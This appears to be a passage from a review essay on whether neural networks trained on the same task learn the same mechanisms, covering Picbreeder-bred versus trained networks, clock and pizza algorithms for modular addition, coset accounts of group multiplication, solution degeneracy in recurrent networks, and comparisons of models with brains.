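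One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors with no set target bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into an ordinary layered one. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it conventionally to reproduce the skull.

In the bred network, the left and right halves of the image match from the early layers on, whereas in the trained network they don't match until the output layer. The bred network also has different units for features such as the eyes and the mouth. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights, the bred skull opened its mouth or winked, while the trained one became distorted. The contrast remained when they changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The trained network therefore seems unlikely to contain the same features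 in rotated form.

They attribute the difference to the order of discovery. Picbreeder's visitors found a symmetrical pattern long before they found anything like a skull, and images descended from that pattern inherited its symmetry. The website's evolutionary algorithm may matter less than this order. An earlier study used the same algorithm to aim directly at finished Picbreeder images, and the resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals.

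Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because separate pieces handle what could be one regularity, and entangled, because pieces that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large models have the same defect. If so, an explanation of how a model adds up pencils might not hold for how the same model adds up chickens, and the possibility Horgan raised would occur in an artificial system. GPT-3 got a sum right when it was about office supplies and wrong when it was about farm animals, but GPT-4 got both right. Wrong answers are also only indirect evidence about mechanisms, and the direct evidence comes from networks that each draw one small picture.

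### Small tasks and ordinary training

Someone who expects networks to converge can accept all these results and still doubt that they apply to large models. Most of the tasks are small and simple, and Cao and Yamins expect solutions to vary most on such tasks. Some of the pluralists' evidence supports that expectation. Méloux and colleagues found fewer valid explanations as they increased the number of logic gates a network was trained on from one to four, though there was no significant decrease after that. Kumar and colleagues concede that a network trained to draw trillions of skulls might come to represent symmetry only once, and they leave that experiment to others.

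Ordinary training also reaches few of the possible solutions. Qian and Pehlevan had to add an explicit penalty to get a solution other than the usual one, and language models are not bred the way visitors to Picbreeder bred pictures. A researcher who wants to apply an explanation of one conventionally trained model to another may therefore never encounter the alternatives.

A pluralist can answer that this defence gives up part of the contravariance principle. If networks agree because of how people train them, the agreement may end when the training or the architecture changes, and such agreement is no reason to expect a match with brains. Scale does not obviously help either. The number of valid explanations rose steeply with network size, and in D'Amour and colleagues' study, a larger, more accurate image classifier still behaved differently on corrupted images depending on the random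 seed. Méloux and colleagues accept that their findings might not apply to language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

The pluralists have the better argument about whether different mechanisms can perform the same task. They have much less evidence about how often large, conventionally trained models use different mechanisms, which matters more for whether an explanation of one model holds for another.

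### Evidence that would separate the two views

The most direct test of the contravariance principle would be to make a task harder while keeping the architecture, network size and training method fixed. Some experiments already vary difficulty, but counting the solutions that ordinary training produces is not enough to test the principle. Training could favour simple solutions so strongly that the count stays low at every level of difficulty.

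Researchers would therefore also have to search for alternatives, with a method like Qian and Pehlevan's, and keep only networks as accurate as the originals. If such networks became harder to find as the task got harder, this would suggest that the task itself was limiting which algorithms could solve it. If they remained easy to find but ordinary training did not produce them, the agreement would be due to training, and explanations could be expected to transfer only between similarly trained networks. If ordinary training produced several algorithms on hard tasks, explanations might fail to transfer even between similarly trained networks.

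Counting the mechanisms behind a behaviour requires a rule for when two mechanisms differ. One reasonable rule is that two networks use different mechanisms only if an intervention chosen in advance affects them differently, and the difference is larger than the variation between repeated analyses of a single network. Without an agreed rule, researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same networks, as in the dispute over whether networks learn one algorithm or several for modular addition.

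## Modular addition: one algorithm or several?

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, the modulus. With p = 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 1, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1. The mathematics is well understood, and a researcher can run a small network on every pair of numbers, so the task has become a standard test case for interpretability. Some researchers cite the task as a counterexample to the universality hypothesis, and others as support for it.

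The networks receive a and b as arbitrary symbols, so they have to learn from examples that 3 comes between 2 and 4. Each network outputs a score for every possible answer c from 0 to p − 1, and its prediction is the answer with the highest score.

### The clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The networks memorised these pairs early and only much later got the other pairs right, a delay known as grokking. In the account Nanda and colleagues gave of the trained network, it adds numbers much as one adds hours on a clock face:

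1. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind round the circle.
2. It adds the angles of a and b. The network holds only the cosine and sine of each angle, so it has to multiply them, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar formula for the sine.
3. It scores each answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

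With p = 7 and k = 1, the number 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The angles add up to 411.4°, or 51.4° after a full turn, which is the angle of 1. The scores for 3 + 5 at two frequencies are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

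Adding the second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Additional frequencies matter more when the modulus is large. With p = 113 and the single frequency k = 1, the right answer would lead by only about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A weighted sum of the five scoring formulas explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the network's error considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it.

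### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described networks that do not multiply the coordinates of a and b. These networks average the two points and work with the midpoint, which lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza:

midpoint = cos(πk(a − b)/p) × (cos(πk(a + b)/p), sin(πk(a + b)/p))

The second factor points at half the angle of a + b. If the first factor is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle of a + b in either case, because the 180° reversal becomes a full turn. With p = 7 and k = 1, the midpoint of 3 and 5 is at 205.7° and the midpoint of 0 and 1 is directly opposite, at 25.7°. Doubling either angle gives 51.4°, the angle of 1.

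A network can double the angle with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU units can compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Modular addition without black-boxes* how a whole layer of trained units does this. Each unit contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the total area approximates an integral that equals the required score. They confirmed this in another 150 transformers.

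The pizza algorithm's score for each answer is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The distance depends on a − b, so some pairs give a much weaker signal than others with the same sum. The table shows this distance for every pair that sums to 1 modulo 7.

| Pair | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
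| 0 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

The signal is weakest when the two points are nearly opposite each other, and on a 12-hour clock it can vanish. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is exactly at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. A network needs a second frequency to separate such pairs.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on two transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. In each, they kept only one circle of the number representations. The constant-attention network then got 32.8% of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles, the constant-attention network reached 91.4% and the ordinary one 100%.

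With one circle left, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. But in intact pizza networks, the scores look more like a clock's. Yip and colleagues found that these networks also use secondary frequencies, each twice a main one, to compensate for nearly opposite pairs. So researchers can't reliably use an intact network's outputs to tell the two algorithms apart, and the intervention is better evidence.

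### Which designs favour which algorithm

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with different mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. They classified the networks using two measures. The first is how similarly an answer's score responds to small changes in the representations of a and b. The pizza algorithm treats the two inputs symmetrically, whereas the clock's multiplication generally does not. This similarity was 99% in their example pizza network and 33% in their example clock network. The second measure is how much the right answer's score depends on a − b.

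Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm. Ordinary attention multiplies one quantity computed from the input by another, and the clock algorithm needs this multiplication. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

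These comparisons cover only a minority of the trained networks. Zhong and colleagues set a strict standard for how circular the number representations had to be, and only 34% of one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers met it. In some of the others, the representations lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and they left the algorithms of those networks for later work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nonetheless calls a circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Since the clock and the pizza both start from a circle, finding one doesn't show which of the two algorithms a network uses.

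### Permutations: matrices or cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and unlike in modular addition, the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn one family of algorithms for all such groups. The network assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the elements. It then scores each answer c by

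trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the clock is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues examined simple feedforward networks and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all of them used this family. But most groups have several suitable sets of matrices, and networks trained from different seeds used different sets. Across 50 networks trained on S₅, even the number of sets varied, and the networks did not always learn the simplest. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. If they are right, we can't assume that two training runs will produce networks that use the same matrices.

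In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on S₅ and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every unit responds to cosets, here sets of rearrangements with something in common, such as moving object 1 to place 5. Combining two rearrangements moves object 1 to place 5 if the first moves it to some place j and the second moves whatever is in place j to place 5. A unit can check this with addition alone. It assigns the first rearrangement 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where object 1 goes. It assigns the second the negative of the number for the place whose object moves to place 5. The two numbers add to zero exactly when the places match. Together, the checks for all 25 combinations of object and place identify the result.

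Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence that the networks multiply matrices fits equally well with the networks using cosets. For example, an answer that shares many cosets with the right answer also gets a high score under the trace formula. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is just the number 1 or −1.

Their interventions are more persuasive than this overlap. If a unit works by cancellation, reversing the sign of both numbers should not affect accuracy, but reversing only one should ruin it. Across 128 networks, accuracy was 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, since a unit would then respond to any mismatch instead of only half of them. The networks' error did fall, even though they had not been trained with that function. Stander and colleagues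 say that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then found a structure that connects the two accounts. The matrices in these networks permute a small set of vectors. For S₅, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each of the objects that S₅ permutes. The permutations that send one given vector to another form a coset, so each account describes part of the same structure.

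Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without running the network on every input. An explanation that leaves out something important gives a low guarantee or none. Their proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the S₅ networks and ran three times faster than checking every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55%, their explanation may be incomplete, or the proof method may be too crude.

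### A single abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock, the pizza and the other solutions are versions of one procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number on both lists.

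These lists are cosets. They exist only because 91 is 7 × 13, but researchers usually train networks with a prime modulus such as 59 or 113. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of neighbouring numbers on the circle for one frequency. For example, in the table of scores for 3 + 5, the answers with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 at k = 1, and 1, 4 and 5 at k = 2. Only 1 is in both sets.

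They also derived how many frequencies a network needs. If it uses m frequencies chosen at random, the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, it beats every wrong answer by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 59, with ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough, and nine are enough for a modulus a hundred times as large. In clock, pizza and simple feedforward designs, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no learned number representations, which uses about p/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding depth or learned representations changes this.

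They then replaced the units' inputs with fitted sine waves. Across many training settings, depths and designs, accuracy did not fall. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

This is good evidence that units in different designs compute similar functions, but the evidence for approximate cosets as a separate discovery is weaker. The definition of an approximate coset allows a run of almost any length, and a sine wave at one frequency is always positive over a single stretch of its circle. If we already know that a first-layer unit follows a sum of such waves in a and b, learning that it is active on approximate cosets adds little. The researchers also fitted the waves to each network after training, so the test shows that the description fits but not that it predicts.

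### Is the clock really a pizza?

McCracken and colleagues accepted that clocks and pizzas might be different ways of carrying out the abstract algorithm. Several of them soon made a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in practice, and that transformers with ordinary attention also learn pizzas.

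They grouped the first-layer units by frequency and studied their inputs before ReLU. In both designs, each input was close to

cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + ψ)

They proved that if φ and ψ are equal in every unit, the group's activity forms a filled disc, made of the midpoints in the pizza algorithm. If φ and ψ are independent, the activity forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps a and b separate. Under these assumptions, the clock's circle can't appear in this layer. In one pizza network and one clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in such a group, and the activity formed a disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks of the two designs also had very similar patterns of φ and ψ.

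Part of the disagreement with Nanda and colleagues may come from where each group measured the units' activity. Nanda and colleagues fitted the activity after ReLU, which can itself turn a sum of waves into something that contains products.

However, when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied Zhong and colleagues' two measures to their own networks, the results for the two designs overlapped but differed significantly. The researchers call the gap on the symmetry measure "very strong". Some units in the ordinary transformers also respond directly to a + b, as a clock requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that attention acts as a nonlinearity too weak to turn every unit into a clock unit.

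When Zhong and colleagues left each network with one circle, the ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on a − b. A disc alone doesn't explain this, because a transformer that used only midpoints should have failed on nearly opposite pairs, as the constant-attention network did. The few units that respond to a + b might account for the difference. One could remove them and see whether the ordinary transformer then fails on the same pairs. If it does, it uses the pizza algorithm with a small but important addition, and an explanation without that addition would give wrong predictions.

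The universality claim also has to become more abstract to cover a fourth design, which receives a and b side by side and learns a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same solution because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. But the signal for opposite pairs is weak on the disc and not on the torus, so the two shapes lead to different predictions about errors.

### What a shared description can predict

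Whether these networks do the same thing depends on how much detail the description includes.

| Description | Networks it fits | Prediction about an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are correct | Any fully trained network, and a lookup table | None |
| Several frequencies score the answers, and the scores add up | Clocks and pizzas | Removing a frequency makes particular wrong answers more likely |
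| The network averages two points and doubles the angle | Pizzas | With one circle left, nearly opposite pairs fail |
| The frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | One trained network | Removing 35 does harm, but removing 36 does not |

The second description covers what McCracken and colleagues say the designs share, and we can use it to predict which wrong answers will score closest to the right one. In the example with p = 7, these are 0 and 2 after removing k = 2, and 4 and 5 after removing k = 1. They are the same for clocks and pizzas, because the pizza's extra factor changes every answer's score in the same proportion. But to predict which pairs of inputs will fail first, we also need to know whether the network averages or multiplies.

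A fair test of the shared description would use new networks with different designs, seeds and moduli. Researchers would measure only which frequencies each network uses and how strongly, then predict which wrong answers would gain most if they removed each frequency. If the predictions were about equally accurate for every design, the shared description would be enough for predicting these errors. If they were accurate only when researchers also knew the network's design, the description would be too abstract.

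The test also needs a network on which the predictions should fail, such as one still in the memorising phase of training. Nanda and colleagues found that a network in this phase gets its training pairs right without using the frequencies it later depends on, so removing those frequencies should barely affect its accuracy on those pairs.

An even more impressive result would be to predict what a network will learn before training it. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) attempts this for groups such as S₅, with a construction that uses only the group's multiplication table and the way its elements permute the inputs. If such a method worked across network designs, the match between its predictions and the trained networks could not come from researchers fitting a flexible description to networks they had already examined.

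## Do harder tasks make systems more alike?

If the contravariance principle is right, networks trained on a harder version of a task should differ less from one another than networks trained on an easier version. Researchers can test this without working out how any network performs the task. Huang, Singh and colleagues did so with 3,400 recurrent networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025). Their findings support the principle for one way of comparing networks' activity but not for another, although they concluded that the findings validate it. The findings also conflict with Cao and Yamins' advice about network size.

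### Four tasks and three ways to make them harder

The networks are of the simplest recurrent kind. At each time step t, the activity h of the units is

h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b)

where x is the input, W_h holds the weights between units, W_x holds the input weights and b is a constant for each unit. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of the activity. Huang and colleagues trained 50 networks from different seeds in each of 68 conditions, usually with 128 units. They stopped training soon after a network reached a set error, so that all the networks they compared did the task about equally well.

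| Task | What the network must do | What the trained activity contains |
|---|---|---|
| N-bit flip-flop | Hold the last nonzero input on each of N channels | 2^N stable states |
| Delayed discrimination | Indicate which of two pulses was larger | States that store the size of the earlier pulse |
| Sine wave generation | Produce a wave at the frequency that the input specifies | A cycle for each frequency |
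| Path integration | Track a position from speed and direction | A map of the arena |

In the flip-flop task, each channel receives 0, 1 or −1 at every step, and its output must equal its last nonzero input. Three channels have 2³ = 8 combinations of remembered values, so the network needs eight stable states. With 32 channels, it needs more than four billion. A network can store each channel's value separately, so it doesn't have to learn these states one at a time.

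The researchers made tasks harder mainly by adding channels, each with its own input and output. For path integration, they increased the number of dimensions from two to three. In delayed discrimination, they also tried a longer delay between the pulses and an extra output for the size of the difference.

Adding channels fits Cao and Yamins' definition of a harder task unusually well. A network that remembers eight values can also remember three if we hold the other five inputs at 0 and ignore their outputs. Every solution to the harder version therefore solves the easier one. This isn't strictly true of Cao and Yamins' own example of photographs and simple shapes.

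### Comparing activity that changes over time

Huang and colleagues compared behaviour by doubling the length of the trials, or just the delay in the delayed discrimination task, and measuring how much the error varied across the 50 networks. They compared weights by reordering one network's units to match another's as closely as possible, then measuring the remaining distance between their recurrent weights.

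For the dynamics, meaning how activity changes over time, they used a method called dynamical similarity analysis:

1. Record each network's activity over time.
2. For each network, find the matrix that best predicts the next step from recent activity.
3. Rotate or reflect one network's matrix to bring it as close as possible to the other's, and measure the distance that remains.

Suppose the activity of two networks circles once every ten steps, but one network uses two units and the other uses all 128. Both matrices rotate the activity by 36° per step, so the distance between them is zero. A network whose activity dies away has a matrix that shrinks the activity, and no rotation can make it equal to the other two. The variety in each condition is the average distance over all 1,225 pairs of networks.

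### Dynamics converge while weights spread out

As the researchers added channels, the networks' dynamics became more alike in all four tasks, and their errors on the longer trials varied less. Their weights, however, became less alike. In delayed discrimination, the longer delay and the extra output had the same effects. The pattern for dynamics and weights also held in networks trained to predict a chaotic system and in gated recurrent units trained to produce sine waves.

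Huang and colleagues plot these changes but do not give their sizes in numbers. They estimated the noise by comparing two halves of the activity recorded from the same network. This noise averaged about a tenth of the distance between networks, so harder tasks made the networks more alike but not identical.

The noise level, which is the distance measured within one network, also fell as the tasks got harder, from 0.011–0.013 to 0.006–0.009 in the flip-flop task and from 0.023–0.037 to 0.010–0.018 in path integration. A network can't become more similar to itself, so the method may give smaller distances on harder tasks, which may explain part of the fall in distance between networks. Dividing the distance between networks by the distance within one network would give a fairer comparison.

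Another concern is that some of the agreement is inevitable because the networks must produce the same outputs. The output depends on three directions of a network's activity in the 3-bit flip-flop task and on 32 in the 32-bit task. Any two networks that solve the task must match along those directions, so adding outputs makes them more alike even if the rest of their activity varies as much as before. For this reason, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) excluded the activity that drives the output when they trained networks to differ from one another. Excluding it here would show whether the rest of the activity also converges.

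The result for weights may also have a simple cause. Harder tasks moved the weights further from their starting values, and larger weights are further apart even when they are no less related. Two unrelated lists of weights, each with a geometric length of 5, are about 7.1 apart, and doubling both lengths doubles that distance.

Yamins and Nayebi argue that their theory predicts the combination of converging dynamics and diverging weights. On their account, a hard task determines the computation, but many sets of weights can carry it out, because units can be reordered, weights can be rescaled, and some units can be redundant or unused. But the distance measure already ignores the order of the units, and rescaling the weights of a tanh unit changes what the network computes. That leaves redundant and unused units, and a harder task should leave fewer of those in a network of fixed size, so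 they don't explain why the weights spread out as the task gets harder.

### Difficulty also changes how networks learn

A network can sometimes solve a task by changing its weights only slightly and using the random features it started with. Researchers call this lazy learning. In feature learning, training reshapes the network's internal activity to suit the task. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks caused more feature learning. To test its effect separately, they kept each task the same and changed a setting that controls the amount of feature learning. More feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike, as harder tasks did.

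Harder tasks might therefore make networks more alike by changing how they learn, even if the number of possible solutions matters little. Researchers could separate these explanations by making the task harder while holding feature learning fixed. One result already suggests that difficulty has a separate effect. On longer trials, harder tasks made the networks' errors vary less, whereas feature learning made them vary more. Huang and colleagues suspect that strong feature learning makes networks fit their training conditions too closely. Networks with similar dynamics may still behave differently under new conditions.

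The paper also uses "contravariant" in a second sense, for a factor that makes networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike, or the reverse. Difficulty and feature learning are both contravariant in this sense. A factor is "covariant" if it makes both dynamics and weights more alike, or both less alike. Whether a factor is contravariant in this sense is irrelevant to Cao and Yamins' principle, which concerns only difficulty and how much solutions vary.

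### Static representations did not follow the pattern

An appendix to the study compares the networks' representations without regard to time. It uses SVCCA, a score that reduces each network's activity to its main directions and measures how strongly linear combinations of them correlate between networks. By this measure, harder tasks did not consistently make the networks more alike.

Huang and colleagues argue that a recurrent network computes through changes in its activity, which the static score misses because it treats each moment as a separate sample. This is a good reason to prefer the dynamical measure for these networks. But most of the evidence that larger models converge comes from linear regression, CKA and neighbour overlap, which are also static scores. The result for dynamics therefore gives little support to claims based on those scores.

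In these experiments, the choice of score determined whether the principle held. This seems to count against Yamins and Nayebi's suggestion that looking for the right way to compare models with brains is "a bit moot" because different standards of similarity converge when tasks are hard. They could reply that their theory assumes hard enough tasks and networks with no redundant units, and nobody has shown that these tasks and networks meet those conditions.

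### Larger networks were more alike

Cao and Yamins expected their approach to work best with networks just large enough for the task, since spare capacity allows more solutions. But when Huang and colleagues compared networks with 64, 128 and 256 units, the larger networks were more alike in their behaviour, dynamics and weights on every task. In a summary of the study under the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks to researchers looking for shared mechanisms and smaller ones to those studying individual differences.

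The result depends on how one enlarges a network. Widening usually makes learning lazier, so the researchers rescaled the weights and the learning rate to keep feature learning roughly constant. Without the rescaling, they saw the same trend except in the flip-flop task, where the widest networks learned lazily and their dynamics became less alike. An earlier draft of the paper said that network capacity, like task difficulty, has opposite effects on how alike the networks' weights and dynamics are.

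Part of the result may come from how Huang and colleagues measure differences in weights. In the uncorrected networks, the starting weights are random numbers between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units. The distance between two unrelated sets of starting weights is about √(2n/3). To compare networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divide the distance by the number of weights, n². For unrelated networks, this score falls from about 0.0016 with 64 units to 0.0002 with 256, although the larger networks are no more alike. The weights in the corrected networks are scaled differently, but the score for unrelated networks still falls with width. This problem does not affect the results for behaviour and dynamics, which still need an explanation.

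Larger networks can't have fewer possible solutions, because they can do everything smaller ones can. For example, adding 64 units with all-zero weights to a 64-unit network gives a 128-unit network that does exactly the same thing. If trained networks vary less as they grow, the reason must be which solutions training finds. Cao and Yamins could therefore be right that spare capacity allows more solutions and still give the wrong practical advice. Less variation among larger networks fits Huh and colleagues' suggestion that training favours simple solutions more strongly in larger networks.

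Averaging is a less interesting possible reason that wider networks are more alike. A few units with unusual starting weights may influence a 64-unit network a good deal, but such peculiarities would partly cancel out in a 256-unit network. If so, untrained networks should also become more alike as they get wider, and researchers could subtract that effect.

The experiment may also have used larger networks than Cao and Yamins had in mind. A 3-bit flip-flop could need far fewer than 64 units, so even the smallest networks may have had plenty of spare capacity. Testing the advice properly would require shrinking the networks until training began to fail, at several levels of task difficulty.

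Spare capacity does not seem to be the main influence on how alike networks become, at least within the range tested. Adding channels to a 128-unit network uses up capacity and widening the network adds to it, yet both made dynamics more alike. Another result is closer to what Cao and Yamins would expect. When the researchers penalised networks for having many nonzero weights, or for having weights that a few patterns could not describe, the networks became more alike in all three respects. These penalties reduce how much of its capacity a network uses. Together, the results favour penalising complexity in a large network over starting with a small one.

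Yamins and Nayebi offer a partial answer for large models. They argue that one should compare the number of units a task requires with the width of a layer, not with the total number of parameters. They expect this ratio to be moderate or high in real models, since adding capacity to language models keeps improving their predictions. A large model might then have little spare capacity. This argument can't explain why widening networks made them more alike on a 3-bit flip-flop task, because adding units doesn't make that task more demanding.

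### Shared topology and different geometry

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, compared recurrent networks with different architectures and nonlinear functions on three tasks. The geometry of the networks' activity varied considerably, but the topology of their fixed points, the states at which activity stops changing, varied far less.

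In a flip-flop task with three channels, for example, the eight stable states might lie at the corners of a cube in one network and of a long, slanted box in another. The geometry differs, but in both networks an input on one channel moves the activity along an edge to the neighbouring corner.

Some of this agreement follows from the task itself, since a network without eight stable states could not remember all eight combinations. The method also requires the compared networks to have the same number of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report that the vast majority did, but the requirement excludes the networks that differ most obviously. Turner and colleagues, who did not have this restriction, found several topologies among networks with identical settings.

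The same study found that networks integrating evidence used similar, roughly linear dynamics, although the number of dimensions involved depended on the architecture. If one of these networks is explained as accumulating evidence along a line, we could expect that explanation to hold for the others, but a more detailed account that specifies the number of dimensions might not.

### One memory task with opposite solutions

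A very simple task shows how far possible solutions can differ from the ones training finds. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) analysed networks that receive a pulse and must output its size after a delay. The task doesn't constrain the output at any other time.

They looked for the solutions that use the smallest weights and the ones that use the least activity. With small weights, the best solution stores the value along a single direction until the output. Ordinary training also finds this solution when the starting weights are small. With low activity, a good solution passes the value along a chain of directions and amplifies it on the way, so that activity is strong only around the time of the output. In their linear model, such a chain uses activity of roughly πτ/N, where τ is the delay and N is the number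 of units, so doubling the number of units halves the activity.

This fits the claim that easy tasks have many different solutions. But Huang and colleagues measured only how much trained networks vary, and 50 networks trained in the usual way would probably all learn similar solutions.

A brain may also face constraints that ordinary training doesn't impose. The solutions with the least activity were the most sensitive to noise, so a brain that needs to save energy and tolerate noise has to compromise. Qian and Pehlevan modelled a motor area in which patterns that account for little of the activity have a large effect on behaviour. Their model reproduced this property best when they required robustness to noise and moderately low activity. Networks trained on the task alone could resemble one another and still be poor models of that area.

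### Do better classifiers predict brains better?

The principle began as an explanation of why image classifiers predict the activity of neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT). In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that the more accurately a network categorised objects, the better it predicted these neurons. Yamins and Nayebi describe similar correlations for hearing and language. They also note that untrained networks with a good architecture predict neurons well above chance, though usually not as well as trained ones, so architecture accounts for part of the match.

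Later studies found limits to the trend in vision. Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that classifiers had become worse at predicting IT neurons as they became more accurate at labelling photographs. In 2024, Gokce and Schrimpf found that the match to neurons levelled off as they scaled up networks and training data, while the match to behaviour kept improving.

The task being too easy can't by itself explain the decline. Requiring higher accuracy on the same photographs makes a task harder in Cao and Yamins' sense, since every network that gets 90% right also meets a requirement of 70%. A better defence is that the principle applies only to systems that solve the task. If a classifier distinguishes dozens of dog breeds more accurately than any monkey could, the monkey doesn't solve the task at that accuracy, so the principle gives no reason to expect the classifier to match the monkey's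 brain. This defence is testable, because it implies that the most accurate classifiers should keep becoming more like one another even as they become less like brains.

In 2023, Feather and colleagues found another kind of evidence by generating model metamers, which are images and sounds that produce almost the same activity in a late layer of a network as a natural image or sound does. People often could not recognise them, and neither could many other networks. So the networks differed in which stimuli they treated as equivalent, even though they had learned to recognise the same categories. Researchers would miss this difference if they only fitted network activity to neurons' responses to natural images, because those images include nothing like the metamers.

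### Grid cells and the choice of training targets

Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of several regularly spaced places. Several groups had found similar units in networks trained on path integration (tracking position from one's own movements), which suggested that the task requires them. In 2022, Schaeffer and colleagues trained thousands of networks and found that most learned path integration without developing grid cells. The cells appeared only with particular design choices, including how the training targets encoded position. In a reply, Sorscher and colleagues argued that existing theory explained which choices produce grid cells.

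On either account, whether a network develops grid cells depends on more than the task of tracking position. If the choices that produce grid cells also reflect real constraints on the brain, the networks may still explain why the brain has grid cells, but the explanation would rest on those constraints as well as on the difficulty of the task.

### Preferred axes and comparisons between animals

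The results so far mostly concern linear matches. Yamins and Nayebi cite 2024 work by Khosla and colleagues in which brains and networks also shared preferred axes, so single units in one had counterparts in the other. This stricter agreement makes it less likely that a flexible linear map produced the match.

A 2025 study of vision transformers failed to find preferred axes. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the study searched the wrong part of the network. According to their theory, these axes should appear inside the attention and MLP components but not in the residual stream, the running total to which each component adds its output. Their reply protects the theory from a negative result, but researchers can test it by looking inside those components.

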